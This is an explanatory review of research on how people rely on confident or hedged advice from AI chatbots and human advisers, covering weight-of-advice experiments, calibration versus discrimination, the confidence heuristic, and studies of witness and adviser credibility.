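# How people weigh confident and hedged AI advice they cannot verify

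## What it means to trust advice one cannot check

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT many everyday questions, and often they cannot check the answers themselves. For example, an office worker might have to report by noon how much notice her company must give to leave a supply contract. She has no time to read the forty-page contract, so she pastes it into a chatbot and gets back a summary with a notice period of 90 days. She must judge how far to trust that figure by how sure the wording sounds, how well the tool has done before, and whether 90 days seems plausible to her.

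Advice may be stated flatly ("The notice period is 90 days") or with a hedge, words that signal doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". Psychologists have studied for decades how people weigh advice from one another, and researchers now run similar experiments with AI. People often ask AI for advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, cite a 2025 count of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users, most of whose messages ask for information or practical guidance.

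### Why advice goes unchecked

The office worker lacks the time to check. With a free afternoon, she could find the clause and read it. A colleague who had the time might still lack the knowledge, if the clause depends on a legal term he does not understand. And if the notice period is in an annex that only the supplier holds, nobody in the office can check it, however much time or legal training they have.

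A later deadline would remove the first obstacle and hiring a lawyer would remove the second, but the third may remain until the company tries to leave the contract and learns what it owes. By then the answer may come too late to be useful, and Jones and colleagues point out that in many fields people get no timely feedback on whether advice was right.

People also leave advice unchecked when they could have checked it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that an AI had made up. The lawyers were trained to look up cases and presumably had access to the law reports. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute such lapses partly to limits on time and mental effort, because people accept the output by default when a task demands more than they can process.

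Access is the easiest of the three obstacles to isolate in an experiment. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, isolated it with a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picks one out of 24 and places it. They showed recordings of the game to 210 adults in the United Kingdom, in five groups, and asked what each would do after a given move. The 41 people who saw only the AI's messages said they would accept 78% of its wrong moves. The 43 who read the same messages but could also see the board said they would accept 30%. The groups differed only in whether they could see the board, and the gap is large, though these were stated intentions about a recording and the figures may not carry over exactly to live play.

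### Trust, reliance and selective reliance

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is whether she acts on the advice. In their account, a person's beliefs about a machine influence her trust, her trust shapes what she intends to do, and she acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine but leave it off because switching it on takes too much effort.

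People also sometimes act on advice from a system they doubt. The office worker may think poorly of the chatbot and still send "90 days" to her manager because it is 11:50 and she has no other answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which people accepted advice from a system they had reservations about.

People's reports of how much they trust or rely on an adviser only partly predict how much they follow the advice. In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), people estimated strangers' weights with an adviser's help, and their ratings of the adviser correlated only 0.44 with the adviser's actual influence in one experiment and 0.20 in another. For AI advice, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on the system and how often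 they followed it, so one accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. Some of the mismatch may be noise, as Sah and colleagues acknowledge for their own measure of influence. Still, a questionnaire about trust is a weak guide to what people will do, so evidence on behaviour deserves more weight.

Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. The ideal is selective reliance, which means following advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong. We cannot tell which of these is happening from the overall rate at which people follow advice. In the puzzle experiment, people who could not see the board would have accepted 79% of the right moves and 78% of the wrong ones, so they relied on the advice heavily but not selectively. Those who saw the board would have accepted 65% of the right moves and 30% of the wrong ones.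 They rejected more good moves than the other group did, but the gap between their two rates shows that they could tell good moves from bad.

### The adviser experiment

Most of what researchers know about these matters comes from one experimental design, the judge-adviser system. A person answers a question, sees someone else's answer, and may then revise the original answer. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students to date fifteen historical events. In his sample question, a respondent dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905, sees that another student said 1830, and then gives a final date. Yaniv never showed the correct answers during the task, and he paid a small bonus for each final estimate that beat the average to give the students a reason to use the advice well.

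With numerical answers, the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from her first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 160 lb, hears an adviser say 180 lb, and settles on 175 lb. She has moved 15 lb out of a possible 20, so the weight she gave the advice is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she counted it equally with her own guess, and 1 means she adopted it outright.

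Yaniv's students gave advice a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. On the Suez question, a respondent who guessed 1905 and gave the advice of 1830 a weight of 0.27 would answer about 1885, while one who averaged the two dates would land within two years of the true date, 1869. This is only one question, and the two guesses happen to lie on either side of the truth. But averaging two independent guesses does tend to cancel error, and people who give their own guess more weight lose part of that gain. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own opinion but cannot see those behind the adviser's.

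The measure has some limitations. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the distance between them is zero. It is also hard to interpret when the final answer falls outside the range between the two, though this happened less than 5% of the time in Yaniv's data. Sah and colleagues use absolute distances, so a person who hears "180" and moves away from it, from 160 lb to 150 lb, scores 0.5, the same as one who moves up to 170. Averages can also mislead. A mean weight of 0.3 could come from ten people who each moved 30% of the way to the advice, or from three who adopted it fully and seven who ignored it. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) models advice-taking as a choice among the three responses in its title.

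Many questions offer only two options, so a person's answer cannot move partway toward the advice. In Jones and colleagues' study, participants answer 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, facts and logic, and rate their confidence in each answer. They then discuss five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answer again. The researchers tell the chatbot which answer to argue for, so they can set how often its advice is right. They record whether each participant ends up choosing the chatbot's answer and how much the participant's confidence has changed.

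The first answer matters in this design because it shows what the person would have done without help. Without it, researchers could not tell whether someone who agrees with the AI followed its advice or already held that view. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 of them used the answer, advice, revision sequence. Researchers score the results differently. If a person starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, an older scheme counts this as overreliance, while a newer one leaves the case out because the advice changed nothing. The newer scheme includes only cases where the advice differs from the first answer. It measures how often people with a wrong first answer switch to right advice, and how often people with a right first answer keep it despite wrong advice. Ten of the 22 studies followed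 each scheme, so two papers that report "overreliance" may have counted different things.

The experiments differ from the office worker's case in more basic ways. She never had a first estimate of the notice period, so her weight of advice cannot be calculated. The experimenters also always know the right answer, because otherwise they could not score reliance as too high or too low. The experiments therefore show how people treat advice that they cannot check but someone else can. They largely leave out advice on careers or moral choices, which may have no correct answer.

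### Calibration and discrimination

A source's confidence can be informative in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a source is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUC (also written AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

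Suppose three tools answer the same ten questions about a contract, and each gets six right and four wrong. They differ only in the confidence they attach to their answers.

| Tool | Confidence on the 6 right answers | Confidence on the 4 wrong answers | Calibrated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all six | 60% on all four | Yes | 0.5 |
| B | 99% on all six | 90% on all four | No | 1 |
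| C | 80% on four, 40% on two | 80% on one, 40% on three | Yes | 0.71 |

Tool A gives 60% confidence for every answer, and 60% of its answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to believe. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the same constant 60% to make this point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. Tool B is badly overconfident, because its confidence averages about 95% and only 60% of its answers are right. Yet anyone who noticed that its 90% answers are always wrong could separate its right answers from its wrong ones without a mistake. Tool C is calibrated, and its confidence partly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but one of its five 80% answers is still wrong.

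Real systems resemble tool C more than one might hope. Yona and colleagues find that published AUC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Correcting the puzzle-playing model's average overconfidence did not make its wrong moves easier to spot. GPT-4.1 assigned its chosen piece an average probability of 97%, but 53% of its placements were right, and the AUC was 0.64. Poelitz and colleagues then rescaled the probabilities to average 53%, which cut the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.44 to 0.16 but left the AUC about the same, at 0.62.

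Both properties apply to the person as well as to the tool. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measures them separately for a model's own confidence and for the confidence people place in its answers. A reader can use the model's confidence only if it is communicated to her.

### Sound on average, wrong in the case at hand

Suppose the office worker has asked her chatbot a hundred contract questions and has learned, correctly, that it gets 80% of them right. Her trust is then perfectly calibrated, but right and wrong answers read alike, so she cannot tell which to reject. If her own guesses would be right less than 80% of the time, her best policy is to follow every answer, including the twenty wrong ones. If she is more cautious and rejects twenty answers at random, she can expect to reject sixteen right answers and only four wrong ones, and she would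 still act on the other sixteen wrong answers.

In Lee and See's terms, her trust has low specificity, because it reflects the tool's long-run performance and does not change with the quality of the answer in front of her. Ibrahim and colleagues trace overreliance to trust that does not match what a system can do. No doubt much of it does arise that way, but the arithmetic shows that it also arises when trust matches exactly. Overreliance in this sense is a count of bad outcomes, and a sensible person can have a fair number of them. To do better, she needs a cue that differs between right and wrong answers. A hedge could help if it appears less often on right answers than on wrong ones, and so could her own judgment of the question or a look at page 31 of the contract.

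There are three main views of how people in her position judge advice. The first is that they rely on the confidence heuristic, taking a source's confidence as a sign that it is accurate, and so give a flat "90 days" more weight than a hedged one. The second, which Sah and colleagues contrast with the first, is that people judge an adviser by its record and presume that its confidence matches its accuracy only until evidence shows otherwise. The third is that the wording matters less than getting an answer at all, because once she sees "90 days" on the screen, she loses the doubt that would have led her to check the contract.

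## The view that people take confidence for accuracy

The confidence heuristic is a sensible rule wherever sources tend to be surer when they are right. Suppose the office worker has a colleague who gets 70% of contract questions right, and who says "definitely" on 60% of his right answers and 30% of his wrong ones. In a hundred answers, he would say "definitely" on 42 right ones and 9 wrong ones. Even without knowing any contract law, she can put more trust in the answers where he says "definitely", because 82% of those are right, compared with 57% of the rest.

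The rule works here only because the colleague says "definitely" for a larger share of his right answers than of his wrong ones. If the shares were equal, she should ignore the word and treat every answer as 70% likely to be right. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) cites research showing that people are typically more confident when they are more likely to be right, and that groups decide better than individuals only when their members share how confident they are.

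Confidence is also easy to notice. The office worker would have to remember the colleague's past answers and find out which were right to judge him by his record, and she would need to know the law herself to judge an answer on its merits. She can hear how sure he sounds without effort, even in his first answer. His confidence can also affect whether she asks him at all. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that people are more likely to request advice when they expect it to be good, and that they may expect this because of the adviser's expertise or because of how sure the adviser sounds.

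### Choosing the surer adviser

The best-known test of the heuristic is Price and Stone (2004), *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers, each of whom gave the probability that various stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The extreme adviser was overconfident and might, for example, give a stock a 90% chance of rising when the moderate one gave it 70%. The students tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments. According to a press release on the research from Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone taught, the advisers rated 24 stocks and got the same number right, and two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

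Because the advisers were right equally often, a student who wanted to know only whether a stock would go up or down would have done equally well with either. But the students wrongly inferred that the extreme adviser knew more, and in the third experiment the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct forecasts the students thought each had made. Both beliefs were related to which adviser they preferred, as the heuristic predicts. The mistake would cost an investor money if they trusted the stated 90% and staked too much on it.

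A third of the students still chose the other adviser. The students also saw the two advisers side by side, which made a difference in confidence easier to notice than it would be for the office worker, who has only one answer on her screen.

Precision can have a similar effect. An adviser who puts a man's weight between 168 and 172 lb sounds surer than one who puts it between 150 and 190. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) cites a 2011 paper by Radzevick and Moore, which found that people are more likely to choose advisers who give more precise estimates. *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a Crossing Wall Street blog post about Moore's research, describes an experiment in which volunteers earned cash for guessing weights correctly. Although the volunteers had a reason to want good advice, they preferred confident sources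 enough to forgive a poor record.

Moore argues that competition for clients then pushes advisers to exaggerate how sure they are. If he is right, people's use of the heuristic can make it less reliable. The office worker's rule worked because her colleague had not been trying to impress her. Once he learns that "definitely" wins people over, he may start saying it with wrong answers too, and the 82% would fall back towards 70%. People may also like confident advisers less when they can easily see who was right, which is the central claim of the view that people judge advisers by their record.

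### How an AI's wording changes reliance

Researchers have since asked whether people treat an AI's wording in the same way. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *REL-A.I.* with a trivia game. Participants saw a question, such as one about the capital of Estonia, and the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer. They could rely on the agent, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say that they would look the answer up later, which scored zero. If the gains and losses are equal, relying on the agent gains points on average whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

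Fifty people took part in each of three experiments. In one, participants played with a confident agent, which used strong and moderate wording, and a hesitant agent, which used moderate and weak wording. Participants relied on strong wording 95.2% of the time and on weak wording, such as "it could be", 9.6% of the time. The subject of the question mattered much less. In another experiment, people relied on strongly worded answers 90% of the time in mathematics and 83% in law. The phrases came from models from 2023 and earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, but the result is about how people read English, so it dates more slowly than the models.

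The gap of more than 85 points between strong and weak wording is close to the strongest support the heuristic could get. But the game was designed in a way that would produce such a gap, because participants could judge only by the question and the wording. The office worker also sees the answer itself, "90 days", and may have some idea of whether that is a normal notice period. Choosing to look something up also took no time or effort in the game, because nobody had to do it. A person with ten minutes left before a deadline might well act on "it could be 90 days" without checking.

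In the same experiment, participants relied on moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" about five points more often when the hesitant agent used them than when the confident one did. They seem to have judged each phrase against the way that agent usually talked, so "pretty sure" sounded less confident coming from an agent that was often "certain". Overall, though, they rated the hesitant agent less competent than the confident one (2.45 out of 5, against 3.35), and fewer were willing to work with it again (40%, against 74%).

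Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, extended the game beyond English. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese, and gave everyone 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Participants again saw only the opening words of the AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The researchers separately measured how often strongly worded answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, were wrong. They multiplied this error rate by the rate at which people relied on such answers, to estimate how often a strongly worded answer would be both wrong and relied on.

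| Language | Reliance on strong wording | Strongly worded GPT-4o answers that were wrong | Estimated reliance on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

The last column was calculated, not observed, by multiplying error rates from multiple-choice exam questions by reliance rates from geography trivia. This assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers. The assumption must hold in a game that hides the answers, but elsewhere an absurd answer might discourage some people from relying on it. The error rates are also out of date, because they describe a model from 2024.

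The English reliance rate pools all three groups of bilinguals, so comparing it with the French rate means comparing partly different people. It is fairer to compare the same person's choices in two languages. By that measure, people read French markers of confidence much as they read English ones, and they relied on strong wording somewhat less in German than in English. They relied on wording of every strength, including hedges, more in Japanese than in English.

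Rathi and colleagues explain the Japanese result by convention. Japanese speakers routinely hedge, so a hedge in Japanese gives a listener less reason to doubt the answer. GPT-4o also hedged often in Japanese, where 59% of its markers were weak. Because Japanese users discount these hedges, the hedges protect them less than one might expect. English speakers treated the hesitant agent in a similar way. In both cases, people take confidence as a sign of accuracy, but they first adjust for how the speaker, or speakers of that language, normally talk.

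The English reliance rate of 66% is also far below the 95% in the earlier game. The participants and phrases differed, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often people in general believe a confident AI. The finding that people rely more on strong wording than on weak wording is better supported than any of the percentages.

Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain statements that don't mention certainty, such as "The answer is", even more than on emphatic ones, such as "I'm certain it's". This fits the heuristic less well, because if reliance simply rose with expressed confidence, people should rely more on the emphatic statements. Perhaps emphasis reminds readers that the answer could be wrong, or people may already assume that an AI is confident unless it tells them otherwise.

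### Confidence that the AI never expressed

Colombatto and Fleming tested that assumption in seven experiments. In the first, 113 people watched an agent decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the agent seemed, from 0 to 100, though it never stated its confidence. The researchers described the agent as another person in some blocks of trials and as a robot in others, but used the same statistical process to generate its choices and response times in both.

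Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54.2 on average and the person's at 45.7. Average ratings were 55.3 for correct choices and 44.6 for incorrect ones. Merely calling the agent a robot therefore raised its apparent confidence by 8.5 points, not far short of the 10.7-point difference between correct and incorrect choices. Faster choices also seemed more confident, and this effect was somewhat stronger for the robot. Participants also rated the robot as more trustworthy.

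The difference between human and machine also appeared when the agent answered a general knowledge question about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. The difference was not reliable when the agent had to name the emotion on a face, which people may not expect machines to do well. In a fifth experiment, 52 people made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the choice of an algorithm or another person. They took advice more readily from the algorithm.

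In the last experiment, with 57 people, the researchers looked for the cause. Participants first watched two algorithms and saw whether each choice was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then set both to 65% accuracy and stopped showing the outcomes. Participants still thought the algorithm that had started out more accurate was more confident.

The students in Price and Stone's experiments used the confidence heuristic, inferring ability from confidence. These participants did the reverse and inferred confidence from an ability they already believed in. If both inferences happen in one person, they could reinforce each other. Someone who thinks chatbots are good with documents may hear confidence in a plain "90 days" and then take that confidence as a further reason to believe the answer, which would count her original belief twice. Colombatto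 and Fleming did not test the whole loop, but the possibility makes other evidence harder to interpret. When a person follows a plain answer from an AI, she may be responding to how confident it seems, or her faith in AI may be producing both the reliance and the impression of confidence.

These agents picked out patterns and compared countries, and none wrote paragraphs of prose, so the results may not transfer fully to chatbots. The effect of speed, in particular, may differ. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* describes research in which brief delays made a chatbot's replies seem more thoughtful and useful. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a reply can seem both less confident and more thoughtful. But it means that speeding up a chatbot would not be enough to make people trust it more. Other features of a reply, such as the length of an explanation, may also convey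 confidence that isn't stated in words.

### When an adviser admits uncertainty

If people simply wanted confidence, they should follow a forecast less when the adviser admits that it could be wrong. Gaertig and Simmons have tested this idea for several years. In a 2018 paper, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, they found that people may judge advisers more favourably when their forecasts convey uncertainty, for instance by predicting a reasonably wide range of outcomes for a game instead of a single score. But they were measuring opinions of advisers, and people may admire an adviser's candour without acting on the advice.

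Their 2023 paper therefore measured what people did, in twelve studies with 17,615 participants in the United States. In ten of the studies, participants predicted points or hits in upcoming basketball, baseball or American football games. They then saw a forecast, usually from a statistical model. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points, while others saw the same best guess with a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points. In most of the studies, participants chose whether to submit their own prediction or the forecast, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

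The interval made people more likely to follow the advice in eleven of the twelve studies, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. In the largest study, with 3,842 participants, people chose the model's forecast 33.1% of the time with an interval and 30.4% without. Across the sports studies, the gain was about three percentage points. In a study of COVID-19 deaths, the weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.52. These effects are small, so adding an interval is unlikely to persuade many more people. But they are strong evidence against the idea that people punish any admission of doubt, since a real penalty would have been hard to miss in samples this large.

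Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an interval helps because people give credit to an adviser who allows for chance in an event that nobody can foresee. In the twelfth study, 1,959 people estimated how many of 100 survey respondents had given a certain answer, such as preferring politics to sports. They rated the accuracy of an adviser's best guess at about 5.7 out of 9 when it came with an interval and 5.4 when the same guess came without one.

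People can also use an interval to check whether their own guess is plausible, whatever they think of the adviser, and this may explain more of the effect. In the COVID-19 study, people whose first estimate lay outside the interval gave the advice a weight of 0.56 if they saw the interval and 0.49 if they did not. Among people whose estimate lay inside it, seeing the interval lowered the weight from 0.43 to 0.37, perhaps because it reassured them that their own number was reasonable. In the twelfth study, however, seeing an interval did not change how accurate people thought their own estimates were, so this explanation is also uncertain.

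Adding an interval made people more likely to follow advice even when the advice was bad. In one baseball study, the adviser's forecasts were random numbers, and participants' own predictions were closer to the truth. Participants still chose the adviser more often when its forecasts came with an interval (35.4% of choices, compared with 31.1% without one). An interval can therefore mislead people in the same way as a confident tone, by making advice they cannot check look competent.

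The twelfth study does not show whether people care how much uncertainty an adviser admits. They chose the adviser's guess about equally often with a 75% interval (40.6%) and with a wider 95% interval (40.8%). Gaertig and Simmons take this as a hint that including uncertainty matters more than the amount. But a 75% chance of 50 to 62 and a 95% chance of 46 to 66 describe nearly the same uncertainty around a best guess of 56, so a reader who understood the intervals perfectly would also have treated them alike. A test of whether the amount matters would have to widen the interval while keeping the percentage the same.

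The effect of added uncertainty may also depend on the reader. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems in which a tempting first answer is wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise. High scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and saw moderately confident forecasters as more expert, unless the situation suggested that the outcome was nearly certain. The pattern appeared in financial advice, product performance and sports.

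In Price and Stone's third experiment, the students who most enjoyed thinking seemed to like the overconfident adviser more, so thoughtful people may not always discount confidence. This finding points in the opposite direction from the one about people who catch their own mistakes. Both could be true, because enjoying thought and catching one's own mistakes are different traits, but it is hard to predict from them how an office worker who has both traits would react to hedged advice.

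Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. A forecaster could even seem more expert with lower average confidence, as long as it varied more. Judging forecasters this way is more intelligent than simply taking confidence for accuracy. Tool A, with its constant 60%, would not gain any credibility with a reader who did so. But a source whose confidence varies could still be most confident when it is wrong.

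These findings rule out the simplest form of the view, in which more confidence always earns more belief. They are weaker evidence against the view when an AI is answering questions of fact. Gaertig and Simmons studied forecasts, where a prediction stated as certain may suggest that the adviser has not understood the problem. They used numerical intervals and left verbal expressions of doubt to later research. An interval gives the reader a usable range, while "I'm not sure, but" mostly signals that the source may not know. They also point out that in medicine, people may want a clear recommendation even though the outcome is uncertain.

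The contract states the notice period, so anyone who has read the clause should be able to give it without a range. If the chatbot's reply began "I'm not sure, but", the office worker could reasonably suspect that it had missed the clause. If she asked whether the supplier would accept 60 days instead, a flat "yes" might make her suspicious. Taking the kind of question into account is better than trusting every confident answer, but it doesn't help her when the chatbot flatly states the wrong notice period, because she would expect the right one to sound the same.

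## The view that people judge advisers by their record

Right and wrong answers may sound equally sure, but the office worker may also know how the chatbot's earlier answers turned out. Suppose that last month it told her, just as flatly, that another contract renewed automatically, and the supplier later showed her that it did not. According to the second view, that mistake should make her trust "90 days" less, especially because the earlier answer showed no doubt. Psychologists call this the calibration hypothesis, which holds that people find advisers credible when the advisers' confidence matches how often they are right.

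### Confident mistakes

The hypothesis comes from research on courtroom witnesses. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) gave each of 48 students one of four versions of a trial transcript about a campus break-in. The key witness was either certain of his testimony or openly unsure of it. In half the versions he made a mistake, putting the thief's departure an hour and a half earlier than the victim did. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) reports that students found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one when neither made a mistake, but less credible when both did. An unsure witness who got the time wrong was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a certain witness who got everything right.

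In a second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from two witnesses. One was sure of every detail, while the other was sure about the accident and the weather but less sure about their own activities earlier that day. At first, readers found the surer witness more credible. They then learned that both witnesses were right about the weather and wrong about their earlier activities. Jarrett reports that readers now found the less sure witness more credible, while Lebensfeld (2022), in *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated*, describes the two as similarly credible by the end. In both accounts, the surer witness was no longer seen as more credible, although both had made the same mistake.

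This is a reasonable way to treat evidence. The less sure witness had expressed doubt about the one detail that proved wrong, so readers still had no reason to distrust the details that witness was sure of. The other witness had been certain of something false and might be certain of other false things.

Readers might have preferred a modest witness once mistakes came to light. In 2008, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney tested this by making the less sure witness wrong about a detail she had stated confidently and right about one she had doubted. They concluded that good calibration explained whom people believed, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone did. In another experiment, as Lebensfeld describes it, a confident witness named the wrong passenger and lost credibility. Readers then learned that the passenger had an identical twin, who had probably been in the car, and the witness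 regained the lost credibility. People seem to punish unfounded confidence but forgive a mistake that anyone would have made. By the same reasoning, the office worker should forgive the AI for a wrong notice period if she had accidentally pasted in last year's contract.

People can also doubt a witness's confidence before they know of any mistake. Lebensfeld cites studies in which readers learned that a witness had seen the crime under poor conditions, such as bad light or a long distance. Readers lost more belief in highly confident witnesses than in moderately confident ones, and ended up believing both about equally. Lebensfeld tested whether this happened because readers judged the confident witness to be badly calibrated, and found no support for that explanation. This may be because the information about calibration didn't change readers' impressions as intended. The evidence for the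 hypothesis therefore comes mainly from cases where readers knew of a mistake. Even that evidence is limited, because the first experiment had only about 12 students per version, and all the readers were judging characters in a transcript, with nothing at stake if they believed the wrong one.

### How the presumption of calibration differs from the heuristic

Usually, nobody has pointed out a mistake. MacCoun and colleagues propose that in these everyday cases people presume calibration, meaning they treat a source's confidence as a valid sign of its accuracy until they have evidence of how well the two match, and then use that evidence instead.

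For an adviser with no known record, this view predicts the same behaviour as the confidence heuristic. Both predict that the office worker will believe a flat "90 days" more than a hedged one, so experiments in which people choose by wording alone don't show which view is right. The predictions differ once she learns that several of the chatbot's flat answers were wrong. If she uses confidence as a shortcut, she may go on trusting flat answers because they still sound sure. But if she trusted them only because she assumed the chatbot's confidence matched its accuracy, she should stop trusting them more than hedged ones.

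Sah and colleagues add that the heuristic is supposed to be quick and effortless, whereas the presumption may be a deliberate judgment, though they accept that its first step could be effortless too. The main difference between the accounts is whether people use evidence about accuracy when they have it, which Sah and colleagues tested in two studies.

### When people can see the record

In the first study, 184 people, over 90% of them students, guessed the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. For each photograph, they spread their confidence over fourteen ten-pound bands, from 90 to 230 lb. An adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-length picture, then named one band and gave a percentage confidence in it. Participants could revise their estimates before they learned the true weight. Better estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

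Each participant had one of four fictional advisers. Two averaged 95% confidence and two averaged 30%. In each pair, one adviser was right about the first five people and the other was wrong about all five, by two to four bands. For the last five photographs, every adviser was right but gave no confidence level, and participants no longer learned the true weights. This let the researchers see whether the early record still affected how much people used the advice.

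At the end, participants rated their adviser on qualities such as competence and reliability. Among advisers who had been right, the confident one scored 4.00 and the unconfident one 3.67. Among those who had been wrong, the unconfident one scored higher, at 2.84 compared with 2.23 for the confident one. The calibration hypothesis predicts this pattern, which appeared here with advice that participants could use to win money.

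When participants used the advice, they gave accurate advisers a weight of 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, and the adviser's confidence made no reliable difference. Participants described advisers less favorably after confident mistakes than after hesitant ones, but the study did not find that confident mistakes reduced an adviser's influence more.

Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, suggest a harmless reason. Each adviser in the first phase was always right or always wrong, so participants who noticed this gained nothing by also tracking confidence. Stanciu and Fiser also raise a more worrying possibility, that people dislike overconfident advisers for breaching good faith but do not discount their later advice. Sah and colleagues' first study does not show which explanation is correct.

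A weight of 0.54 is also high for advice from someone who has been wrong five times in a row. Participants may have reasoned that an adviser with a full-length picture knew something they did not, even if the adviser was often off by 30 lb.

### When the record is missing or costs something

The second study had 377 participants, again mostly students, and used five photographs. The advisers were the same four types, but the researchers varied whether participants could find out how accurate their adviser was. One group learned this after every photograph, one never learned it, and one could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph. Participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

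| Feedback on the adviser | Weight given to confident advisers | Weight given to unconfident advisers | Did the adviser's accuracy matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | Yes (0.82 for accurate, 0.53 for inaccurate) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | No (0.77 for accurate, 0.79 for inaccurate) |
| One ticket each time | 0.77 | 0.54 | Not reliably |

With free feedback, the results resembled those of the first study. The difference between 0.72 and 0.63 was small enough to be chance, and participants again gave their lowest ratings to confident advisers who were wrong. But they rated accurate advisers about equally whether their confidence was low (4.27) or high (4.41), even though an adviser who is always right but only 30% sure is also badly calibrated. People seem to mind overconfidence much more than underconfidence, and to care about accuracy more than either.

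Without feedback, participants moved almost all the way to a confident adviser's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Unconfident advisers still had considerable influence. This makes sense because 30% confidence in one of fourteen bands is about four times the chance of picking the right band by blind guessing.

Both accounts predict that people without feedback will prefer the confident adviser. But participants' ratings suggest that they only partly presumed calibration. They rated confident advisers 3.54 on average without feedback, and 4.41 when they had seen for themselves that the adviser was accurate. If they had fully believed the stated 95%, seeing the results should have added little. In their estimates, however, they gave a confident, accurate adviser no less weight without feedback (0.89) than with it (0.84).

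Sah and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious when judging an adviser than when using the advice, and that the heuristic may affect their actions more than their judgments. They also mention that participants had little other information, which may be enough to explain the difference.

People who had to pay for feedback bought it about 22% of the time, and 44% of them bought it at least once. They bought it an average of 0.63 times out of five when the adviser was confident and 1.58 times when the adviser was unconfident. Confidence therefore made people less likely to check the advice as well as more likely to follow it. The adviser's accuracy had no effect on how often they paid.

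Not buying feedback on a confident adviser is sensible if the presumption is true, since there is little to learn about an adviser who really is right 95% of the time. It is a bad policy with an overconfident adviser, because people are least likely to look for the evidence that would expose one. Declining to buy could also be sensible for reasons unrelated to the adviser. The feedback arrived only after the participant's final answer for that photograph, so it could help only with later ones and was useless on the fifth. It also cost up to half of what a participant could win each time. The low overall rate of buying is therefore weak evidence of how much people care about accuracy. The difference in buying between confident and unconfident advisers is more informative, because the price and timing were the same for both.

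People who never bought feedback gave confident advisers a weight of 0.83 and unconfident ones 0.42. Buyers weighted the two almost equally, at 0.67 and 0.68, but gave accurate advisers 0.91 and inaccurate ones 0.50. The feedback may not have caused this difference, because participants chose whether to buy it and, as Sah and colleagues warn, the buyers may have been more careful people to begin with.

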